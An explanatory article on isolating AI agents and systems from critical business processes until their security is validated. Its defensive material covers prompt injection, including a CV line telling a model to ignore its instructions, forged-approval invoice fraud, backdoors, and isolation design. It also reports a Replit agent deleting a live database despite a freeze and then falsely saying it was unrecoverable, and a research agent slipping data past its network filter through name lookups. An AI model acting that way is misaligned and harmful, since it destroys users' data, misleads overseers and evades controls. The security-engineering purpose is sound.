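# Ringfencing AI systems until their security is validated

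## What ringfencing an AI system means

Ringfencing an AI system means preventing it from affecting an organisation's critical business processes until the organisation has validated its security. A critical business process is work whose failure or corruption would seriously harm the organisation or the people who depend on it, such as paying suppliers or controlling a chemical plant. Security validation means collecting enough evidence, mainly from tests, to decide whether a system is secure enough for a stated use. While the system is ringfenced, staff can run it, give it copies of real documents and attack it to see what goes wrong, but it cannot move money or open a valve.

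Ringfencing matters most for AI agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still has to act on it, but an agent connected to the payment system can act on the bad answer itself, many times an hour.

### Where the phrase comes from

The wording comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025), a white paper by the World Economic Forum and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford. A diagram in the paper matches security controls to the places where an attacker could get at an AI system, from its training data to the business applications that use its output. One of the controls, listed under application software security, is "Ringfencing AI systems until their security is validated". The same sentence puts this step before the systems go into production, where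 they would run on an organisation's live systems and data rather than test copies, and before anyone integrates them with critical business processes.

That sentence is the paper's only mention of ringfencing by name. The paper doesn't specify what ringfencing consists of, which tests count, or who decides when to end it. The rest of the paper makes clear why the authors wanted it. They describe two ways AI gets into live operations without anyone properly deciding that it should. In one, a pilot project becomes part of daily work before the organisation has assessed the risks, tested the system or trained its users. In the other, a supplier adds an AI feature to software the organisation already runs, such as its human-resources package, and staff start using it. The authors connect this second route with shadow AI, which is AI that people use inside an organisation without its knowledge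 or approval.

To address both, the paper calls for a disciplined move from experiment to operational use, especially in mission-critical applications. Senior leaders should then decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls, or require more controls. The paper also acknowledges that no organisation can remove every vulnerability before deployment. "Validated" therefore has to mean that someone with the authority to decide has judged the evidence sufficient for one particular use, not that the system has been proved secure.

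### Older practices that ringfencing extends

Most of this is familiar to people who run computer systems. Software teams write and test new code on a separate copy of a system and move it to production only when it passes. Antivirus programs quarantine a suspicious file by moving it to a place where it cannot run, and analysts open unknown programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can wipe afterwards. Before a bank lends money based on a credit model, people who did not build the model check it, and bank supervisors formally expect this. An organisation that already does these things well has much of what it needs to ringfence AI.

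Ringfencing has a different meaning in banking law. Since 2019, the largest British banks have had to keep household and small-business deposits in a legally separate entity from their investment banking, which protects depositors from losses elsewhere in the group. That separation is meant to be permanent, whereas ringfencing an AI system, at least in the Forum's version, is meant to end once the system's security is validated.

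### Why language models strain the old habits

Testing on a copy works because ordinary software usually keeps its commands separate from the material it processes, does the same thing each time it gets the same input, and stays unchanged after testing. These assumptions are all less reliable for language models.

The separation between instructions and data is the hardest to restore. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in what a model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model treats that line as an instruction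 even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

Databases had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited for years by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never executes it. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation. The model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything so far, whoever wrote it. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem in language models.

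Developers have partial defences, such as training a model to give trusted instructions more weight, or marking outside text with special tokens so that the model can more easily tell it apart. A survey of the field, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), finds that such methods lower the risk without removing it, and that the studies behind them use different agents, attacks and measures of success. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, "if attainable", and includes how to define that separation precisely among the unsettled questions.

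Programmers can usually fix the flaws testers find in ordinary software before it goes live, but an AI system goes live still vulnerable to prompt injection. Testers therefore also have to ask what an attacker could do after an injection succeeds. David C suggests estimating this by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. Security staff call this worst case the blast radius, the most damage that can result if one component is compromised or misbehaves.

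An agent that behaves safely in one test run may behave differently in the next. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies, warns that an agent may take different actions in response to prompts that look identical. The causes include randomness in the model and differences in the rest of its context.

Many organisations rent their model over the internet, and the supplier can replace or withdraw it. The organisation's test results are then for a model it no longer uses. An AI feature added in a routine update to office software causes a milder version of the same problem, because the software passed its checks before the feature existed.

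An attacker can also compromise a system before it reaches the organisation. Poisoning is tampering with the data from which a model learns. The World Economic Forum paper gives the example of a lender whose credit-scoring model produces wrong scores because an attacker corrupted its training data. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants through training data or the model's files, and that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. For example, a model could read thousands of invoices correctly and return a false account number only when a certain phrase appears in the footer. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the testers would have no reason to try the phrase.

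### An example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical manufacturer wants an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send them, including attachments. It can search purchase orders to check that somebody ordered the goods at the invoiced price, and it can look up the company's records on each supplier. When an invoice matches an order, the agent fills in the payee, amount and bank account for the payment and adds it to a queue. At the end of the day, a clerk releases the queue to the bank.

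Anyone can write to that mailbox. Suppose a fraudster learns that the manufacturer buys bearings from a certain firm and sends an invoice in that firm's name. The invoice lists a real order and the right amount, but a new bank account. The fraudster adds in the email that the finance department has already approved the change. The agent finds the order, confirms that the amount matches, accepts the claimed approval without checking it, and prepares the payment. The clerk sees a familiar supplier and a genuine order number among two hundred other lines, and releases the money.

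That email makes a false statement, but it doesn't look like an attack on a computer because it contains no hidden text and no order to ignore earlier instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the usual picture of "instructions hidden in data" misses such cases. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, that clause claimed an authority the user had never given. Two widely used injection filters, both made by Meta, could barely tell the versions apart. They scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

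The filters had a poor chance of catching the lie, because that required comparing the email with what the user had authorised, and they saw only the email. The paper makes this point and also argues, informally, that no fixed rule can solve the problem. If the agent believes claims of approval, attackers will forge them; if it ignores them, it will also ignore the true ones and stop being useful. The argument is convincing for an agent that has nothing to check a claim against. The manufacturer can compare the account number with its own records and telephone the supplier when the two differ. But somebody has to build that check outside the model, and has to notice that it is missing before the first forged invoice arrives.

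If the agent is ringfenced, the forged invoice does no harm. The agent works on copies of the mailbox and the orders, and the payments it queues go to a dummy account. The false payment is recorded in a test log, and the testers learn that the agent treats a claimed approval as real.

A stricter rule would permanently keep the agent away from payments. David C passes on a suggestion from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. No company lets a stranger prepare payments, so an agent that reads strangers' emails should not prepare them either. This simple rule would stop the fraud, but it would also rule out the invoice agent as the manufacturer conceived it, because the agent's whole job is to read strangers' emails and prepare payments.

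### A restriction with no end date

The cyber agencies of five countries lean towards the stricter side. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on agents that it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could instead be simplified or dropped.

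One of their scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors, and for convenience gives it wide access to the financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity. The remedy the agencies stress most is least privilege, giving a system only the access its task needs.

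The Forum would lift the restriction once the individual system's security is validated, which a manufacturer can work towards on its own timetable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". No single company can bring the whole field to that point, and the agencies give no date or test for when the field has reached it. They also doubt that current evaluation methods are good enough, a central problem for any plan to lift restrictions after testing.

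Yet the same guidance recommends expanding agents' access and autonomy in phases as experience accumulates, and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. This advice has little use if agents never move beyond low-risk work. The most workable reading is probably that an agent should start on the harmless part of a job, and that people, never the agent, should decide whether it may do more. The manufacturer would then let the agent match invoices to orders while a clerk still enters every payment.

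One of the six agencies, Britain's NCSC, later gave similar advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre issued interim recommendations in August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The recommendations also cover higher-risk deployments, where organisations should run agents in robust sandboxes, limit them to the resources the task requires, and not rely solely on the model's built-in safeguards. The centre was still writing its formal guidance at the time. It seems to expect organisations to give agents riskier work regardless of the advice issued in May.

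### How many organisations check first

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. In *Securing innovation*, Creese and Joshi used the 37% figure to explain why organisations needed the 2025 white paper, on which both are lead authors. They compared it with the 66% of organisations that expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year.

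The rise is large, but the World Economic Forum asked only whether the respondent's organisation had "a process in place". Either a questionnaire filled in by the supplier or a month of attacks by a test team would count. A yes does not show whether the organisation isolates a tool during the assessment, or whether a bad result has ever stopped a deployment. The 64% comprises 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once, and a single assessment is a weak safeguard when the supplier can change the model the following month.

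The sample also does not represent business as a whole. The World Economic Forum kept answers from 804 people in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers, many of whom were describing their own department's work. The survey closed on 1 October 2025, seven months before the joint guidance on agents came out.

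## Deciding which AI systems to isolate, and from what

An organisation can isolate only the AI systems it knows about, so it has to start by listing them. It then works out which data and processes each system touches, rates the harm an attacker could do by taking control of the system, and chooses how strictly to isolate it. The World Economic Forum paper covers most of this in its steps for senior risk owners, but it doesn't match harm ratings to kinds of isolation.

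### Listing the systems in use

AI can reach live work without anyone deciding that it should, and the four main ways this happens leave different gaps in the list:

- A pilot becomes permanent. The organisation still has it on record as an experiment, so the record understates how much work depends on it.
- A supplier adds an AI feature to software the organisation already uses. The software is on the list, but the feature isn't.
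- Staff adopt a tool themselves, such as a browser plug-in or a chatbot on a personal account. The list has no trace of it.
- Departments run separate projects that nobody coordinates. Each department may know its own systems well, but nobody sees how they interact.

Uncoordinated projects can be dangerous even when each one looks sensible. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing department builds a second agent, which updates supplier records from suppliers' emails. If a fraudster first persuades that agent to change a supplier's account number, the check that would have exposed a forged invoice no longer works. A reviewer who looked at only one of the agents would probably miss the problem.

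Estimates of unapproved AI use range from about a third of workers to three quarters. Thomson Reuters' *AI is Ready but Firms are Not* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026. A third of the lawyers, accountants and compliance professionals used AI their organisation had not approved. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. Up to a third used AI without IT department oversight, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US and put the figure at 49%, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026).

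The 76% at the top of the range comes from a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees by the career site Resume Now, described in HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. That survey counted "personally sourced" tools, and 41% of workers said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, so many of them had no rule against using their own. BlackFog and Thomson Reuters also have a commercial interest in the results, since BlackFog sells security software and Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to the professions it surveyed. Even at the lowest estimate, a company with fifty office workers should expect to find AI it didn't know about.

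Asking staff will not uncover all the AI they use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Employees will presumably disclose even less if their company punishes honest answers.

Much of this use is fairly harmless. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists drafting, summarising, programming and data analysis among the common uses. It also lists support for operational decisions, which is closer to the processes that ringfencing is meant to protect.

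Agents are the bigger worry, and their use is growing quickly. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 30% of regular AI users said their organisation had integrated agents into its workflows, up from 13% in 2025. An employee can also write an agent in a few dozen lines of code. Canale and Soulis point out that such a script has no installer, so it doesn't appear in a list of installed products. Network monitoring may show an encrypted connection to an AI service, but not which program opened it, and it shows nothing if the model runs on the laptop. The script also has the permissions of whoever runs it, so if the manufacturer's payments clerk writes one to save time, it may be able to release payments.

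Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on 12 artificial agents and on ordinary programs that behaved in similar ways. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every ordinary program built to mimic an agent. The detector also checks which service a program contacts. It flagged none of the mimics and found every agent in most runs. But when an agent ran only intermittently, the detector caught it in about one scan in three, and the researchers tested it on a single workstation. Scanning is worth doing, but the company still needs to ask its staff, question its suppliers about new features and look through its software bills.

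### Mapping what each system touches

For each system, the organisation records what the system can read, what it can change, whose permissions it uses and who relies on its output. The World Economic Forum paper also recommends mapping the supporting infrastructure, including databases and the interfaces that programs use to exchange data.

A mistake by the invoice agent can affect more than the payment queue, where its permissions end. The queue determines what the bank pays, the accounting ledger records those payments, and the treasurer uses the ledger to decide how much cash to keep. A map drawn from the agent's permissions would leave out these later effects.

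The map should also include people. Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, argues in *How to deploy AI safely* that the system to analyse is the entire business process, including its staff. The manufacturer's clerk reviews every payment according to the organisation chart but in practice releases them in bulk, so the map should record how much time the clerk spends on each one.

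The finished map shows what to isolate the system from. The main barrier belongs where the system's output enters a critical process, which for the invoice agent is the live payment queue. Another belongs around any data that critical processes rely on, such as the supplier records, which the agent should never be able to edit. It also helps to draw the map backwards, from a critical process such as payroll to whatever feeds it. This can reveal a forgotten pilot whose output somebody copies into a spreadsheet every month.

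### Rating the harm

The organisation should rate the system's blast radius as if an attacker had already taken control. Any estimate of how likely that is depends partly on tests the organisation hasn't run yet, so an early guess that an attack is unlikely is a poor reason for weaker isolation.

An AI system gets a higher risk rating if it acts without human review. The World Economic Forum paper puts AI that informs human decisions at the low-risk end of a scale and AI that drives critical processes by itself at the high-risk end. A reviewer lowers the risk only if they have the time and information to disagree, and it is doubtful that the clerk has both.

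Access to sensitive data strengthens the case for isolating an AI system, even if the system can't act. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, warns that failures are most likely when organisations confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access. For example, an assistant that can search every personnel file but change nothing has very wide access and little ability to act, whereas an agent that books meeting rooms can act but has narrow access.

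Reversibility is easier to judge if the organisation asks how it would undo the damage. It can delete a bad draft or correct a wrong entry in a test database, but it may not recover a payment once a fraudster has moved the money on, and it can't make a leaked contract secret again.

The last factor is how many other processes rely on the system's output. A sales forecast moves no money, but if purchasing, staffing and production planning all use it, someone who corrupts it can damage all three.

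Averaging these factors would underrate some dangerous systems. The assistant that searches personnel files would get a moderate rating because it takes no actions, even though a leak could do severe and permanent harm. It is safer to let the worst factor set the rating, and to ask for written reasons before lowering it. An organisation might also raise the rating if it is a likely target. For banks and some other firms, the law defines certain functions as critical, whatever the firm thinks.

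Zunger suggests a quick way to check the result, which is to imagine replacing the AI with a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires. Few companies would let people in their first week prepare payments based on an email. The comparison probably understates the danger, because some of the new hires would ask a colleague about the changed bank account, whereas the same weakness in the agent affects every invoice it handles.

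### Following the harm outwards

Analysts can easily underestimate the risk a system poses if they consider only the first thing that goes wrong. A harm-propagation tree maps the consequences that follow from one event. The analyst writes down the event, lists what it could directly cause, and then does the same for each item on the list. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2019) developed such trees from insurance claims in *Analysing cyber-insurance claims to design harm-propagation trees*. Axon is also a lead author of the World Economic Forum paper, which reproduces a tree that starts with a business interruption and branches into restoration work, legal advice, public relations and regulatory fines.

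For the invoice agent, a tree could start with the forged invoice from the bearings supplier:

- The agent queues a payment to the fraudster's account, and the clerk releases it.
  - The manufacturer loses the money.
    - It still owes the real supplier, so it pays twice.
    - It hires lawyers and investigators to try to recover the first payment.
  - The ledger shows the invoice as paid.
    - Nobody looks for a mistake until the real supplier complains.
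      - The fraudster sends more invoices in the meantime.
  - The real supplier receives nothing.
    - It stops delivering bearings.
      - A production line stops.
        - Customers get their orders late and claim compensation.
  - The finance director switches the agent off.
    - Clerks process every invoice by hand, and honest suppliers wait longer for payment.

The payment may be one of the smaller losses. If the company keeps few spare bearings, the stopped production line could cost far more than the invoice.

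The tree also shows where a control would help most. Either ringfencing or telephoning the supplier about a changed account prevents the false payment and everything below it, while keeping spare bearings protects only the production line. University of Oxford and AXIS's *Calculating residual cyber-risk* (2020) illustrates the effect by simulating losses from cyberattacks. Adding encryption, which limited the harm that could follow a data theft, cut the largest likely loss from around $60 million to around $20 million when controls were moderately effective.

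Those amounts depend on the model's assumptions. The researchers treated every control as either working or failing because they had little data on how well controls perform in practice. The events in the trees have a firmer basis, because the researchers mapped harms from more than 70 real cyber-insurance claims, including fraudulent invoices and payments to fraudulent accounts. Companies were losing money in these ways before they had AI agents that could be deceived. But claims leave out harm that nobody noticed or insured, so the finance and production staff should add their own branches.

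Each tree covers one starting event. If the manufacturer comes to depend on the invoice agent, it should draw another tree that starts with the agent failing on the last day of the month. Ringfencing before launch would do little to reduce that risk, and the company would need clerks who still know how to process invoices.

### Three levels of isolation

No standard fixes the number of levels, but three are enough to separate the common cases.

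| Level | Example | What an attacker could do | Isolation until security is validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A drafting assistant that uses only public data | Put false or offensive text in a draft | No connection to internal files or business systems; a person checks and sends every draft |
| 2 | A read-only assistant that searches internal records | Extract confidential records, or mislead staff who rely on its answers | Invented or masked records; no open route to the internet; a small group of testers |
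| 3 | An agent that can move money | Send payments to a fraudster repeatedly | A separate environment with copied data and dummy accounts; no passwords or keys that work on live systems |

Level 1 relies mainly on staff keeping confidential material out of the tool. Staff can fail to do this, as Samsung found in 2023 when employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The company responded by banning generative AI tools for its staff, according to Canale and Soulis. An organisation that expects people to paste in customer data should treat the assistant as level 2 from the start.

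At level 2, a read-only assistant can still leak data. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make it include confidential figures in a message or web link that goes outside the company. The assistant therefore needs restrictions on where its output can go, as well as on what it can change.

The invoice agent belongs at level 3 even though the clerk releases the payments, because the agent still chooses the payee and the account. If the manufacturer removed the agent's access to the queue and had clerks enter each payment from their own records, the same model could operate at level 2. The level therefore depends on the system's connections as much as on the model, and the organisation has to rate a system again whenever it gets a new tool or data source.

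Putting everything at level 3 would be simpler, but it would delay the drafting assistant for a separate environment and attack testing that protect against harm it cannot cause. It would also take testers away from the invoice agent. Some staff would not wait. In a survey by BCG (2025), 54% said they would use AI tools even without authorisation. Shiva Varma, an analyst at Gartner, says in Digital Terminal's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprises Will Decommission Autonomous AI Agents by 2027* that over-restricting simple agents slows delivery and leads people to develop their own in secret, while under-restricting more autonomous ones increases operational and security risk.

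Under a uniform light rule, the payment agent has to pass only the questionnaire that suits a drafting assistant, so the company may discover the agent's abilities only after it has paid a fraudster. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents in live use. Such a gap could arise if a company approves a tool for reading invoices and a later update lets it pay them.

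## How the isolated environment is built

The invoice agent and other level 3 systems need isolation in six places: the network, the computer the agent runs on, its accounts and passwords, its data, its tools, and the records of what it did. Strong isolation in one place can't make up for missing isolation in another. For example, a virtual machine may keep an agent off the company's servers, but that helps little if the agent holds a password to the live payment system.

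Written instructions don't count as a layer. In two of the incidents described below, an agent destroyed live data despite explicit safety rules from its users. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) presents an open-source isolation system and assumes that an attacker controls everything inside it, including the agent. The same assumption suits a ringfenced agent, because testers will try to take control of it and will sometimes succeed.

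### Network

The environment should block every outgoing connection except those to an allowlist of approved destinations. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, with a separate allowlist for each type of agent. The research and development agents can reach the model supplier, a code-hosting service and a project tracker. The network blocks and logs any other connection attempt. If a prompt injection causes one of these agents to try to send patient records to an attacker's server, the connection fails.

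Allowlists are harder to get right than they look, because people write them as domain names but networks send traffic to numeric addresses. Large services change their addresses often, so someone has to keep updating the rules or use software that tracks the names. An attacker who controls a name can also point it at a machine inside the company. To guard against this, Tracekit Box looks up each name outside the sandbox, refuses internal addresses, and connects only to the address it has checked.

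Name lookups can carry data out. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter didn't cover. Tracekit Box gives its virtual machine no network card, so the agent can't make lookups. All traffic passes through a program on the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine.

Even a perfect allowlist controls only which destinations a system can contact. An allowed service may pass on whatever it receives. Ghosh gives the example of a download service that fetches files on request and could relay company data. Some of Maiti's agents may contact Slack and Telegram, which many outsiders also use. The filter usually can't inspect the messages either, because most connections are encrypted.

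Tracekit Box can hold an unlisted connection for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it. This is convenient for a developer at a desk, but for a ringfenced system it is safer to refuse unlisted connections outright, since a tester who gets twenty requests in a morning will probably start approving them without reading them.

### Computing

An agent that opens strangers' attachments, or writes and runs its own code, may run an attacker's program. The computing layer confines that program. Methods of confinement differ mainly in how much of the operating system the agent shares with other software.

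Containers share more of the machine's software than the other isolation methods do. Each container has its own view of files and network connections, but all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container and get into the others.

A sandbox called gVisor adds its own kernel layer, which intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and makes reading files 20% to 40% slower. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so a user would hardly notice the added delay.

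A small virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor helps enforce the separation. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine, and that program is much smaller than a kernel. Tracekit Box uses one called Firecracker, which starts in at most a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job a fresh machine.

Downloading the software an agent needs can take much longer than starting the machine. A full test of Tracekit Box took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the disk image, starting the machine and running 13 checks. *Readie* (2026) attributes slow starts to uncertainty about which software packages an agent will request. In 30.8% of the sessions it analyses, agents requested new packages after their first turn. These downloads also need a network connection, which weakens the network layer. For a fixed job like invoice matching,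 an organisation can avoid both problems by installing all the software beforehand.

Stronger isolation seems to add little to the total time a task takes. *Airlock* (2026) compares a hardened sandbox with an ordinary one on the same tasks, running each six times. Local work took a third longer, at 20.7 seconds per task instead of 15.5. But the user's total wait rose only 7%, from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, because the model's replies accounted for most of it. Tool calls that used the network heavily took 39% longer, while those that mostly used the disk were unaffected. The agent in this comparison already ran in a sandbox, so isolating an unprotected agent would presumably add more than 7%.

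Even a container can add too much overhead for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues this for code that runs for 50 milliseconds, and proposes confining the program with Linux's built-in restrictions instead. The design aims for a start-up time under 10 milliseconds. The program still uses the host's kernel, though, so this method is a poor choice for an agent that handles attachments from strangers.

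The functions an agent loses in a sandbox may be a bigger nuisance than the time it loses. *SideKernel* (2026) runs 23 tests of what a coding agent can still do inside each of five sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The sandboxes serve different purposes, so this isn't a general ranking, but even the best two failed four tests. An organisation should try its agent's real tasks in a sandbox before choosing it, because staff who can't get their work done will look for a way round it.

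Isolation software has flaws too. Ghosh tested parts of Tracekit Box with malformed input, a standard way to find bugs, and fixed nine problems as a result. The first version of Tracekit Box also lacks an extra restriction that Firecracker offers to protect the host. A ringfenced agent should therefore not share a host with anything critical.

### Identity

The agent needs its own account, with no rights in production. If it uses an employee's account, it can do everything the employee can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them took an action.

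The AI system's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove its identity) should expire quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. They also advise checking permission at every request, because an agent that relies on an approval from its start-up can keep acting after that approval should have lapsed.

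Old credentials tend to pile up where agents can find them. An audit of Maiti's agents found 12 keys in a single agent's start-up file, including one for the company's code and one for its model supplier. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. Someone should search the environment for leftover credentials before testing starts. When Tracekit Box copies a project into the sandbox, it leaves out common types of credential file.

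Never giving the agent a key is safer still. In Maiti's design, the agent sends a request without a key to a separate program beside it, which holds the keys, adds the right one and forwards the request. Tracekit Box similarly uses a placeholder, which a program on the host replaces with the real key only when the request is going to the key's own service.

An attacker who takes over the agent then can't steal the key and use it elsewhere, but can still ask the program to make any request the agent is allowed to make. Hiding a key that can release payments would not stop the agent from releasing them, so the key itself must lack that permission.

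### Data

An isolated environment can use three kinds of records, and the most realistic are also the most harmful if they leak.

Synthetic records are a good choice for the first tests because they are invented, so nobody is hurt if they leak. But invented invoices tend to be tidier than real ones. Real suppliers misspell order numbers, combine three deliveries on one bill and send photographs of crumpled paper.

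Masked records are real records with substitutes in place of the sensitive values. The substitutes must be consistent across records. If the bearings supplier is "Supplier 214" in the emails but "Supplier 38" in the purchase orders, the agent can't match the two. Substitute bank account numbers must also have a valid format, or the agent's checks will reject every invoice. Masking works well on database columns but badly on free text, because names, prices and references to other customers can appear anywhere in a supplier's email.

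Plain copies reproduce the live records most faithfully. Isolation prevents an agent from corrupting the live records, but a leaked copy does as much damage as a leaked original. An organisation that uses plain copies should protect them as strictly as the originals and delete them after the tests.

Data should flow only into the environment. If the agent's corrections travel back to the live database overnight, the agent is already in production.

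### Tools

An agent acts through its tools, so the environment has to replace every tool that could change something real. A simulated service accepts the agent's requests and returns plausible answers without carrying out the requests. A read-only copy lets the agent search current records without altering them. Both are imperfect stand-ins. For instance, a simulated service may not enforce the real service's limits on the number of requests, as Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*.

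The database itself has to enforce the read-only rule. If the agent's account can write to the records and the rule appears only in the tool's description, a model that finds another way to reach the database can change the records.

In a dry run, the agent carries out its task and the system holds the results back. Sandlock's design collects the agent's file changes, shows them to a person, and then keeps or discards them. Tracekit Box returns an agent's work as a list of proposed changes and requires a separate decision on each file. Dry runs suit changes to files and database entries because the system can discard them. They don't work for emails or requests to outside services, which take effect as soon as they are sent, so the tools that send them need to be simulated.

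Like the level 2 assistant, an agent with read-only tools can still leak data, so testers should look at combinations of tools, such as a customer-record search and a web browser.

### Records and the off switch

The logs should be stored where the agent can't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

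In Tracekit Box, a separate program that the agent can't reach keeps the record of the agent's actions. The program approves and signs each connection or file change before it happens, and anyone can later check the record for alterations. If the program can't write a required entry, the whole sandbox stops. A comparable ledger of actions made tasks take 4% longer in *Airlock*'s tests.

Tracekit Box doesn't record what the agent does inside the virtual machine unless it crosses the boundary, so even a complete log of connections can omit a lot. An intact log also can't show that the work was correct, so someone has to read it and compare it with the task.

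The off switch must work without the agent's cooperation, so sending it a message to stop is not enough. Staff should be able to cut its network connection, cancel its credentials and shut down its virtual machine from outside. They should practise this while the agent is busy, and check that any helper agents it has started also stop. They also need to deal with actions it has already begun, because stopping the invoice agent would not remove payments it had queued ten minutes earlier.

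### When a supplier hosts the model

A company that rents its model over the internet can restrict only the data it sends and the connections it grants. It can't sandbox the model, inspect the model's files for a backdoor or stop the supplier from replacing the model.

An organization still has a good deal of control if it runs the agent software itself. The model only returns text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, the agent software controls whether the tool runs. This software can run inside the isolated environment, where all six layers apply to it. In Maiti's design, for example, the agents run in the company's own sandboxes and call Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

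But the supplier's address is then always on the allowlist, and anything the agent reads may be sent to the supplier. The network layer can't protect that data, so the company has to remove whatever the task doesn't need before the data leaves. How long the supplier keeps the rest depends on the contract.

Sometimes the supplier hosts the whole agent, as with an AI feature in office software. The agent's tools then also run on the supplier's computers, and the customer sees only the logs the supplier chooses to provide. The customer can still give the feature a test account with a test mailbox and no link to live systems. The customer can stop the feature by cancelling the account's access, but this doesn't retrieve data the supplier already has.

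A company can avoid sending data to a supplier by running a model on its own machines. It then has to check the model's files for tampering and pay for the hardware.

### Incidents where a layer was missing

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

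Data separation was the missing layer. Replit used the same database for development and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised, and the agent could write to it. His freeze was only a text instruction to the model, and no part of the system enforced it.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Accounts differ on who restored it. According to Fortune, Lemkin recovered it manually. A Fast Company article, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit and adds that this was "not a catastrophic software failure". The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that customers could restore a whole project with one click. News reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This deserves little weight, because the agent gave it afterwards in reply to a question and was wrong about the recovery too.

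Replit responded by separating the databases, at first in a trial version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now can't modify the live database and reads it only through a read-only copy.

The agent's work can still affect the live database when the customer publishes the app, because Replit then applies any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the customer reading the warning. Some customers would rather not have the separation. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user found two databases "a little annoying" and asked how to go back, and others suggested ways to reconnect them.

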